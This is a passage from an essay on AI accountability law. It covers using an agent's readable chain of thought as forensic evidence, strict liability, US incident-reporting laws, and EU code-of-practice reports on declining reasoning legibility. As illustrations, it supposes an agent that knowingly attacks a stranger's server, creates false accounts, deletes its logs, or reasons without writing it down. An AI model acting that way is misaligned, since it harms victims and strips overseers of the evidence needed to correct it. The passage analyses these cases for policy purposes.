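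An agent's chain of thought can help fill this gap. An agent may not have intentions in the legal sense, but if it wrote that a server belonged to a stranger and attacked anyway, investigators can rule out some innocent explanations. They can also ask whether the developer had seen similar reasoning before and ignored it, which bears on what people at the company knew. If the agent reasons this way without writing it down, investigators won't have that evidence.

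Courts, however, already infer intent from people's conduct, and they could do the same with an agent that creates false accounts or deletes its logs. Legislators can also make companies pay for harm without proof of intent or carelessness, as many countries do for defective products. This kind of liability depends on outcomes, so a victim would be compensated even if the agent left no readable reasoning. It is less useful for deciding whether the company deserves punishment, or what it must change to prevent another attack. I therefore think the argument is a good reason to preserve readable reasoning, but not proof that the law can't work without it.

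Investigators also can't use readable reasoning that the company has deleted. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that American state laws make developers report safety incidents but don't specify what evidence they must keep.

### The EU code of practice

Developers who sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models. The report must describe changes that could affect how well safety measures work, and the code gives the example of a chain of thought that has become less legible to humans. The code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. It also lists transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning among the newer safety measures that developers might adopt. Two days after OpenAI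 released Astra, Constantin observed that the code turns the researchers' 2025 request into a report filed with the AI Office.

The AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026, and can ask a developer for more information. The code doesn't set a minimum level of monitorability or prescribe a test, so two companies could report the same decline in very different terms. The full reports go to the AI Office, not the public. A customer turned down by a bank's AI agent would learn nothing from them about her own case and would have to rely on the GDPR or Article 86.
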